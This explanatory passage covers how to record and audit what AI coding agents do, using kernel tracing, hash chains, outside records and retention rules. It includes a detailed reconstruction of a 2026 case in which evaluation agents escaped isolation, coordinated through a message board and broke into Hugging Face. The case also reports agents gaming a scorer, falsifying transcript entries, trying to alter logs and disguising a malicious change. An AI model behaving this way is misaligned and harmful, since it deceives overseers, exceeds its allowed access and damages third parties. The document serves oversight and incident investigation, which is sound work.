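Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentSight reads the agent's exchanges with the model inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. It also records when the agent's processes start programs, open files or connect to servers. It then links a model reply to an event using three clues:

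- The process descends from the agent's own process.
- The event follows the reply within a short window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A filename, address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

In one test, an agent had to build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed them to a second model, which correctly identified an attack. The linked record can therefore reveal such an attack, but one staged case is not enough to estimate a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

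Zheng and colleagues also timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The tasks took between 0.4% and 4.9% longer with AgentSight, 2.9% on average. An agent's running time varies from run to run, so three runs are too few to measure such small differences precisely.

When several agents work at once, matching commands to processes by time and text can pick the wrong process. If two agents start Python within the same second, a tool that picks the nearest match may attribute one agent's process to the other. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) therefore links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits within a time limit, three seconds by default. It marks these links as inferred, because a match does not prove that the command started the process.

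This rule fails if the true process is missing from the log and one similar process remains. Wong and Chen tested that case and found that ExecWeave could draw a false link. The version that runs on any operating system is prone to missing processes because it only checks at intervals which ones are running. A process that lasted about 16 milliseconds appeared in the log in 18 of 30 trials when the checks were 20 milliseconds apart, and in none when they were 500 milliseconds apart. Many ordinary commands finish that quickly, so a process missing from this log may still have run.

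The portable version also slowed the test programs. The shortest, which normally took about 0.09 seconds, took 408.8% longer, and the longest, at about four seconds, took 62.3% longer. These programs did little except handle files and start processes, while AgentSight's tasks included time spent waiting for a model. The workload probably doesn't explain the whole difference in slowdown, because AgentSight added only 0.4% to a task that compiled a large project. Receiving events from the kernel seems to slow programs less than checking repeatedly, and to give a more complete record.

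Wong and Chen also recorded one real run of AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents. Three agents shared a single process, so an auditor would have needed the framework's own log as well as the operating system's to tell which agent acted.

### How a hash chain detects changes

Once the evidence exists, a hash chain can make later changes visible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

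*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the CSV run, with invented short hashes.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | Maria refuses a package without a version | *h*₁ = H(*h*₀, *r*₁) = 7c1e |
| *r*₂ | Maria approves version 2.3.0 | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *r*₂) = 04b9 |
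| *r*₃ | The agent edits the email test | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *r*₃) = e35a |

To check the log, an auditor recalculates each hash and compares it with the stored one.

- **Editing an entry:** Someone changes 2.3.0 to 2.4.0 in *r*₂. The recalculated hash is now d812 instead of 04b9, so the auditor detects the edit. If the person also replaces *h*₂ with d812, the mismatch moves to *h*₃, which was calculated from the old *h*₂.
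- **Deleting a middle entry:** Someone removes *r*₂, so *r*₃ now follows *r*₁. H(*h*₁, *r*₃) does not equal e35a, and the auditor detects the gap.
- **Deleting the last entry:** Someone removes *r*₃ and its hash. The hashes of *r*₁ and *r*₂ are still correct, so the check passes, even though the edit to the email test has disappeared from the record.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which uses a hash-chained log in a biosecurity system, notes that removing any number of entries from the end of the log still leaves a valid chain. To detect the removal, the auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

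Test results therefore depend on which entries the testers attack. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain exposed all 500 tampering attempts, but the deletions in that test removed only a middle entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) deleted entries at ten positions, including the last, in a log of 10,000 entries. Their basic chain exposed every deletion except the one at the end.

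### Signatures and copies held elsewhere

A plain chain is also weak because its formula contains no secret. Anyone who can write to the log can change *r*₂ and then recalculate *h*₂ and *h*₃, which makes the new chain valid from start to end.

The recorder can prevent this by signing each entry with a secret key, because someone without the key can't produce a valid replacement. An auditor can check a digital signature with a public key, which can't be used to forge entries. But signatures don't reveal the deletion of *r*₃, because the signatures on *r*₁ and *r*₂ are still valid. They also don't protect against an agent or administrator who can use the secret key.

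A copy of the latest hash, held by another organisation, makes both kinds of tampering detectable. Suppose the recorder sends *h*₃ and the entry number, 3, to that organisation as soon as it writes the third entry. If someone later deletes *r*₃, the log ends with *h*₂ after two entries and no longer matches the copy. If someone rewrites the whole chain, its last hash will differ from *h*₃. The other organisation learns nothing about the contents, because it receives only a hash and a number.

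Entries written since the last copy are still exposed. With one event per second and a copy every 100 events, an attacker has up to 100 seconds to remove an entry. More frequent copies shorten this window but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues store their copies on a public blockchain and estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, based on assumed fees.

Few teams need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler when the parties can agree on one in advance. They argue for a blockchain in disputes between organisations that trust no common third party. In such a dispute, an operator could keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each side. Both versions would pass the check, but at most one could match the outside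 copy.

Nian and colleagues grade protection on a rising scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale leaves out who holds the key and who controls the storage, which can matter more than the grade. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

### A valid chain can preserve a false record

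A valid hash chain shows only that the entries have not changed since the recorder wrote them, and even that depends on where the keys and the latest hash are stored. It does not show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the recorder left nothing out.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and altered the harness so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs the harness omitted a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

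Omissions also occur without sabotage. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of the logs for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, yet the logs looked complete.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been changed. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether the records they read had been changed. The model that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A panel of people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

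A separate record worked much better. Dai and colleagues used a proxy between the harness and the model to log every request and reply, and also logged processes and file changes in the sandbox. A program then compared this outside record with the harness's log. The harness had omitted anything found only in the outside record, and had added or rewritten anything found only in its own log. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

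The researchers also tested the method on 84 later runs with a model from another company, using comparison rules they had set beforehand. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. However, each log format requires its own rules, and in an earlier test the rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added more exceptions. No task lasted more than seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to runs of several hours.

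Both parts of the outside record were necessary. In one experiment, a program changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the harness's log, so the proxy's log contained the same false results. The process log still had the exit status of the failed tests, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

### Who should write the record, and where

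A hash chain protects entries only after the recorder has written them, and it loses its value if the agent can rewrite the log and recalculate the hashes. A component that the agent cannot alter should therefore write the evidence to storage that the agent cannot rewrite. Both protections are needed because an agent that can alter the recorder can stop or falsify new entries even if the storage is secure, and an agent that can rewrite the storage can remove accurate old entries.

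K-Dense BYOK follows only part of this rule. The application writes the log, and the agent has no tool for writing to it. But the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent's shell commands run with the researcher's permissions, so a command could probably change it. Elastic's local log has a similar weakness, because Cursor's agent runs under the account of the developer who owns the file. Quickly sending each entry to a central database limits the damage.

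Dai and colleagues came closer to following the rule. They ran the recorder outside the harness, made the proxy the sandbox's only route to the network, and gave the recorder's two parts separate database accounts. No attempt to bypass the proxy succeeded in the 84 later runs.

The team behind the contact-list service could run its agent in a container and record process and network events from outside the container. The recorder's account on the log server would be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The same idea applies outside AI, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two existing controls from the US standards agency NIST, one on separating duties and one on protecting audit information.

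The team also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Elastic lets the action proceed, which is reasonable for most work on a developer's machine. Until the recorder works again, it would be safer to block actions such as deleting customer data. Cursor supports this with a setting that blocks an action if its hook fails.

Independent records can also reveal how much is missing. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log records the delivery. But the authorization server, which issues permissions, has none on file for that email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, even though the agent's log alone seems to support it.

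If every external email has to pass through the gateway, the gateway's log also gives the total number of emails, which an auditor needs to calculate action coverage. However, an email that bypassed the gateway and was missing from the agent's log would not be counted.

All three logs in this example belong to the firm, so a customer who distrusts it might not accept them. Records held by other companies can help. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the proxy's log exactly. An operator who rewrote that log could not have changed the provider's copies.

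### Volume and secrets

Elastic's total averages roughly 200 events per machine per day. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests with synthetic events, a protected entry took 512 bytes, so 13 million such entries would need only about 7 gigabytes. Command output and file versions can take far more space. Dai and colleagues' outside record was 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the recorder kept every version. Without these copies, the record would have been only slightly larger than the logs.

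AgentSight reduces the volume of data by recording only the agent's own processes and their descendants. This is safer than filtering by command name, because an agent can usually reach the same result with a different command. But this approach can miss work that the agent hands to a program that was already running, such as a database server.

A detailed log also collects secrets, because a command may contain an access token and its output may include a password from a settings file. The recorder can remove text that looks like a credential before writing the entry, but it will miss passwords that look like ordinary words. The full output therefore needs encryption as well as the separate, restricted storage that OpenTelemetry recommends.

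Bindschaedler and colleagues' design encrypts each event's content with a separate key. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. The recorder derives the keys for each batch of events from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

### Employee privacy

A log of an agent's activity can also show when the developer using it started work, which projects they opened and how quickly they approved requests. A manager could use this data to rank employees, which has little to do with checking the agent.

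Elastic gave access to the detailed records only to the small team that runs the system. Before the rollout, it published an internal page that explained what it collects, why, and who can search it. Elastic says employees raised no objection in principle.

Elastic also states that it doesn't log file contents, prompts or model replies. But each entry has a field called `raw` that holds the original data Cursor passed to the hook. The log could therefore contain any of these if Cursor includes them in that data, and what Cursor includes can change with an update. Elastic keeps the original data to capture new fields automatically. A stricter recorder would keep only fields from an approved list, but it would lose some evidence.

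### Removing content without breaking the chain

Deleting an old entry would normally break the chain, even if the team has a good reason, such as a developer's request to erase personal data. To avoid this, the team can keep the sensitive content outside the chain. The entry *r*ᵢ contains the time, the type of action, the decision and a hash of the content, while the content itself is encrypted in a separate store. Erasing the content doesn't change *r*ᵢ, so every hash in the chain still matches.

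*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents. When an entry's retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry about the redaction. An auditor can still verify that the system allowed or refused an action at a certain time, but can no longer read the details.

Someone who guesses short content can check the guess against the remaining hash, as with the hashes of email addresses in Sharif's draft. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing, then erasing that value along with the content. The team also has to erase every key that could decrypt a surviving copy. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the batch key can recreate an event's key, so deleting only the event's key is not enough. They caution that such erasure may not satisfy data-protection law if the remaining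 fields still identify a person.

Retention periods require a similar compromise. Elastic's script deletes local files after 30 days because the central database holds the long-term copy. A team that kept all its records for only 30 days could not investigate the malicious npm campaign that went unnoticed for about two years. A team could instead erase full outputs after a few months and keep package names, versions and file hashes for several years.

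When the team deletes the oldest entries, it has to keep the hash of the last deleted one. If it deletes *r*₁, for example, an auditor still needs *h*₁ to check *r*₂. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires retention rules to preserve enough of the chain for verification.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system has to be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. According to Yue Zhao and colleagues, the amended dates are:

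- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. An agent that maintains a sports club's contact list would probably not be high-risk. If a company used a coding agent to build a recruitment system, the logging duty would apply to the recruitment system, but not automatically to the agent that wrote its code.

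The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approved every external email. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 also does not prescribe hash chains or other cryptographic protection. A company could therefore build the required logging and still be unable to prove that an approval took place, or that nobody changed the log afterwards.

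## How investigators reconstruct what agents did

Investigators rarely get a complete execution record. They have to work out what happened from whatever records exist, and estimate what those records leave out. The work usually involves eight steps:

1. Preserve the evidence before repairs, routine deletion or the agents themselves destroy it.
2. Define the scope, meaning the questions, the period and the systems to examine.
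3. Collect records from several sources, preferably ones that different people control.
4. Align the clocks so that events from different sources fall in the right order.
5. Link each action to the files it affected and to the agent or person behind it.
6. Test rival explanations against the evidence.
7. Estimate how much is missing.
8. State how certain each conclusion is, and why.

Investigators often have to go back a step. In the largest agent incident of 2026, they estimated what was missing and, as a result, requested four times as many records.

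### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, the internal server from which they installed packages. Agents also used the server to reach the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

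Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible, and published a detailed timeline on July 27. OpenAI released its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on August 26. The same day, an outside team of Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

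| Investigator | Main records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from an outside sandbox that the agents used, matched with its own platform's logs | July 9–13 |
| OpenAI | Its servers' logs and alerts, the agents' transcripts, and files the agents had stored with another company | April–July |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged | Mostly July 7–13 |

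Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face's own systems. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 28% of the total occurred on July 9 and 10, before the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

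### Preserving evidence and choosing what to examine

Stopping a break-in can destroy evidence. On July 20, OpenAI deleted accounts that the agents had created and reinstalled machines they had taken over. It also kept copies of files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Those files contained Hugging Face credentials, which led OpenAI to connect its own investigation with the break-in.

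OpenAI copied the message board on the same day, which was late because by July 19 agents had administrator access to its server and could have changed or deleted old messages. Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes tried to do this, but saw no attempt succeed. They consider it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any way that matters, but they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy, when altering it would have been easiest. Regular copies on a separate system would have removed this doubt.

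OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind most of the attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the outside team from running the model again to see how often it would behave the same way.

An agreement with OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. It covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions, including what the agents did, how they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, similar behaviour in training since May, and attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account to judge whether it should have noticed the problem earlier.

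The way investigators select records also affects what they find. OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. Such a search finds runs that resemble what investigators already know about, and can miss others. The later set followed a simpler rule and included every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the main message board. It contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

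### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. Without them, investigators could not put the work of a thousand agents in chronological order.

Wijk and colleagues found usable times in the transcripts themselves. An agent sometimes ran `date`, a command that prints the current time, or received a web response that contained it. The investigators used these as fixed points and estimated the times in between by assuming that every message took equally long. If an agent saw the time *t*ₐ at message *a* and the time *t*_b at message *b*, the estimate for a message *k* between them is

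*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ) × (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at message 200 and 14:10 at message 250. The estimate for message 220 is 14:04, because 20 of the 50 messages had passed. If one command just before message 220 took eight of the ten minutes, the true time would be almost 14:09.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Nearly 300 estimates had larger errors, the worst of about nine hours. The test was easier than the real task because known times tend to occur close together. As a separate check, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read from transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated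 were accurate to within a few minutes.

The estimated times are accurate enough to show that the attack spread through the message board over several hours, but not to show which of two agents acted first if their times are a minute apart.

### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The copy of the message board contained about 1.2 million entries that began with the letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most were fragments of files, because the agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries to share it. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators found about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some they could not classify. Counting entries as messages would have overstated the agents' communication about 17-fold.

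Finding the author of a message was harder. The server's log was little help with the activity in June, because many agents had logged in with the same credential. Agents often included a name in their messages, but they had chosen these names themselves. One agent took almost the same name as the agent whose work it was continuing. The investigators at first thought the shared part of the names referred to a project phase, and learned otherwise only on their third visit to OpenAI.

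The investigators looked for the tool call that had written each message. This linked the message to a particular agent, to the reasoning before it and to the work that followed. They could also see which agents had read the message and what they did next. For example, they could follow stolen credentials from the agent that posted them to others that used them.

An action's description can be as misleading as its name. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary network diagnostics. An investigator who had only the title and description might have overlooked the change.

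Without the transcripts, the investigators would have had little evidence. The word-choice method that Nian and colleagues describe might have identified which agent wrote some of the text, but it is much less accurate without agent identifiers, and the operator has to set it up before the agents start work.

### Estimating what is missing

The message board and the transcripts overlap, so investigators could use one to check the other. Each message on the board should also appear in its author's transcript. If it doesn't, some or all of that transcript is missing.

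Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had a language model search every transcript for the action that produced each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others, it found the agent but not the action. In three of these, the agent had apparently written the message after its transcript ended. In two, a reset had returned the agent's container to an earlier state and wiped that part of the transcript. The model found no author for the remaining message.

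A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for shares close to 100%, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.93, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. The investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, which is within that range. A separate calculation from the length of the resets suggested that the resets had wiped 3% to 4% of the activity.

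Based on the sample, an estimated 99% of messages had an author somewhere in the dataset, with an interval from 94.6% to 99.8%. The investigators' claim of "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support.

In Nian and colleagues' terms, this estimates action coverage. The relevant actions are messages, and the board is the second source that supplies the total. The estimate doesn't cover the files the agents shared or what they did without writing to the board. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through Artifactory. If both estimates are right, the investigators had the actions that wrote at least 88% of those messages (0.95 × 0.93).

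The same kind of check had given a very different result ten days earlier, when the investigators had only about the first 285 transcripts. In that sample, 15 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the author of only three. With so few messages, the true share of traceable messages could have been from 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them the larger set.

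The additional transcripts let the investigators work out how the agents' largest joint projects had developed. The investigators also used them to find false entries they had previously missed in some transcripts. If the team had published after its second visit, its account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

### Testing rival explanations

In its first account, Hugging Face did not determine who was behind the attack. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model without safeguards. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

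Three days later, OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

The match did not prove that OpenAI's agents were the attacker, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where someone else could have found them too. Hugging Face's logs provided stronger evidence. They contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files. Another attacker would have been very unlikely to leave both.

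The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the attack that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents wanted to find out how the automated scoring worked.

The outside team has the better evidence for its view. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in a forbidden way, so they didn't submit these answers. Stolen solutions would therefore have been little use to many of them, but information about the scorer would have helped. The agents' written reasoning and what they spent most of their time on before the attack both support this view.

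Still, the agents did download private benchmark files, so Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given the records it had. About 700 agents were involved, so both motives were probably present. Reasoning text alone would be weak evidence, but here it is consistent with the agents' actions.

Both reports point to impossible tasks as the reason the agents started to cheat. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If difficulty had made no difference, their share should have been close to 22%.

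This is strong evidence of a link, but it does not show that impossibility alone was the cause. Agents that fail to solve a task also tend to work longer, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do. To separate the two effects, investigators would have to compare agents that worked equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

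The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, yet models have produced correct answers for 78% of the tasks. The estimate may be too high, or some of the correct answers may have come from shortcuts. Shortcuts are plausible because OpenAI's version of the benchmark apparently did not check how an agent got its answer.

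### Alerts before the break-in

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of the agents' behaviour three times before the attack on Hugging Face, so a lack of records was not the main problem there. At another company, missing records might be the reason an incident like this goes unnoticed.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's report mentions no action |
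| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation that used Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, which had failed the night before | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
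| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The June 27 alert is the most revealing. Responders had correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance. They treated the July 5 incident as a server problem. The repairs closed the routes agents had used so far, and on July 8 agents found new ones.

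Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is hard to judge because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and doesn't report how many false alarms it raises. Another alert might not have helped, since staff had already let an evaluation continue after one. OpenAI addresses that failure more directly with a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

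### Using language models to read the logs

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which was too little time for anyone to read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and a million tokens is the length of several long books. The team left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The computing would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

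Hugging Face also used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. This helped the company reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days, but its disclosure doesn't cover how accurate the analysis was.

Hugging Face's first attempt to analyse the logs failed because commercial models refused to process them. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before they need one. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until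 OpenAI turned off its filters for them, an exception few investigators could expect.

The models also made serious mistakes. In the outside investigation:

- One model left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception did not pick up the false transcript entries. A later search designed for this purpose found many but still missed some.
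- A database that a model built from the transcripts contained about 110,000 messages, well above the number on the board. It probably included many messages that agents had tried to post without success.

The models' judgement was also a problem, because they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One model's summary of the false "network diagnostics" proposal did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second model to check the case, its response suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the proposal.

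GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable choice for the analysis, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. The investigators found no sign of deception in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any. A second analysis with another company's model could have reduced this risk, though the two models might still have made some of the same mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without the models. Both seem right, so investigators have to choose which results to check by hand. They can easily verify a search result that points to a particular passage, but a claim that something never happened is much harder to check because the model may have overlooked a counterexample.

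### How certain the findings are

The message board, the transcripts, OpenAI's servers and Hugging Face's logs provide clear evidence for the central findings, that the agents shared the board and attacked Hugging Face. Even if one of these sources were wrong, the others would be enough to establish both findings.

The estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack is less certain because a model produced it by classifying the transcripts. A closer look at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack supports the overall picture, since more than 90% of them took part.

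Negative findings are the weakest. A search for agents that tried to warn a person found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. The early search for deception shows how much such a search can miss. Wijk and colleagues often write that they "cannot rule out" something they did not find. They also leave some questions open, such as why many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

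The transcripts were not fully reliable, because over 7% of them contained false tool-call entries. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

OpenAI seems to disagree, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs are different from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside team. Investigators could settle such a question with a second record that the agents cannot reach, like the outside record in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

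### How independent the investigators were

OpenAI announced in July that METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike would review its findings. Outside reviewers add little if the company controls what they see and publish, and OpenAI had considerable control over both. It chose the period and the records, and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data.

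The restrictions limited what readers can check. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase or omit the rest. OpenAI also removed details about how the main model was trained. In one case, the investigators lowered an estimate of lost activity from 7.5% to between 3% and 4%, but the reasons for the change are not public, so readers cannot verify the lower figure.

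The investigators give a more favourable account of the arrangement. OpenAI invited them back twice, provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers. They took no payment, although they received free computing. Their report opens by stating that, apart from the cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because they could have refused to make it.

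The investigators also acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say the conflict influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The sample of 100 messages offers some protection against selective disclosure. If OpenAI had withheld many transcripts of agents that used the board, the investigators would have found many messages without an author, but they found one. To hide an active agent, OpenAI would also have had to remove its messages and probably other agents' replies to them. The check cannot detect withheld records of activity outside the board or after July 13.

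Hugging Face's evidence matters because OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's logs and the two companies had different interests. Where their accounts agree, as on the stolen credentials and the end of the attack on July 13, readers don't have to rely on one company's word.

Much of the public criticism concerned OpenAI's own report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for including almost none of the models' original reasoning, unlike the outside team's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out what OpenAI has not disclosed.

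Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, and the duty applies only once a model is.

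## Combining the checks and the record in one pipeline

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to piece together most of their evidence afterwards. A team can make such an investigation easier by arranging its checks in time order and deciding in advance what stops the work, who may override a stop and which evidence to keep. The pipeline for the contact-list service could have five stages.

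| Stage | Check | What stops the work | Who may override | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Scan of the agent's settings, skills and MCP servers | A critical finding or an unreviewed change | Maria | Scan report, hashes of the settings |
| Before each action | Approval policy, sequence rules, package checks | A refusal, or a review nobody has completed | Maria for reviews, nobody for refusals | Decision, policy version, approver |
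| During execution | Sandbox limits and an outside recorder | A forbidden connection or a failed recorder | Maria, after finding the cause | Process, file and network events |
| Before merge | Static analysis, original and hidden tests, human review | A new finding, a failed test or missing evidence | A code owner who didn't assign the task | Reports and approvals for the exact commit |
| After deployment | Comparison of runs, new advisories, service logs | An unexplained change or a newly reported flaw | The service's owner | Alerts, decisions, incident notes |

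The order of the checks depends on which actions the team can still undo. The package check has to run before installation, but the team can wait until the merge to review the edit to the email test.

The agent should never be able to override a stop. Whenever a person overrides one, the pipeline needs to record their name and reason so that an auditor can distinguish the override from a fault in the gate.

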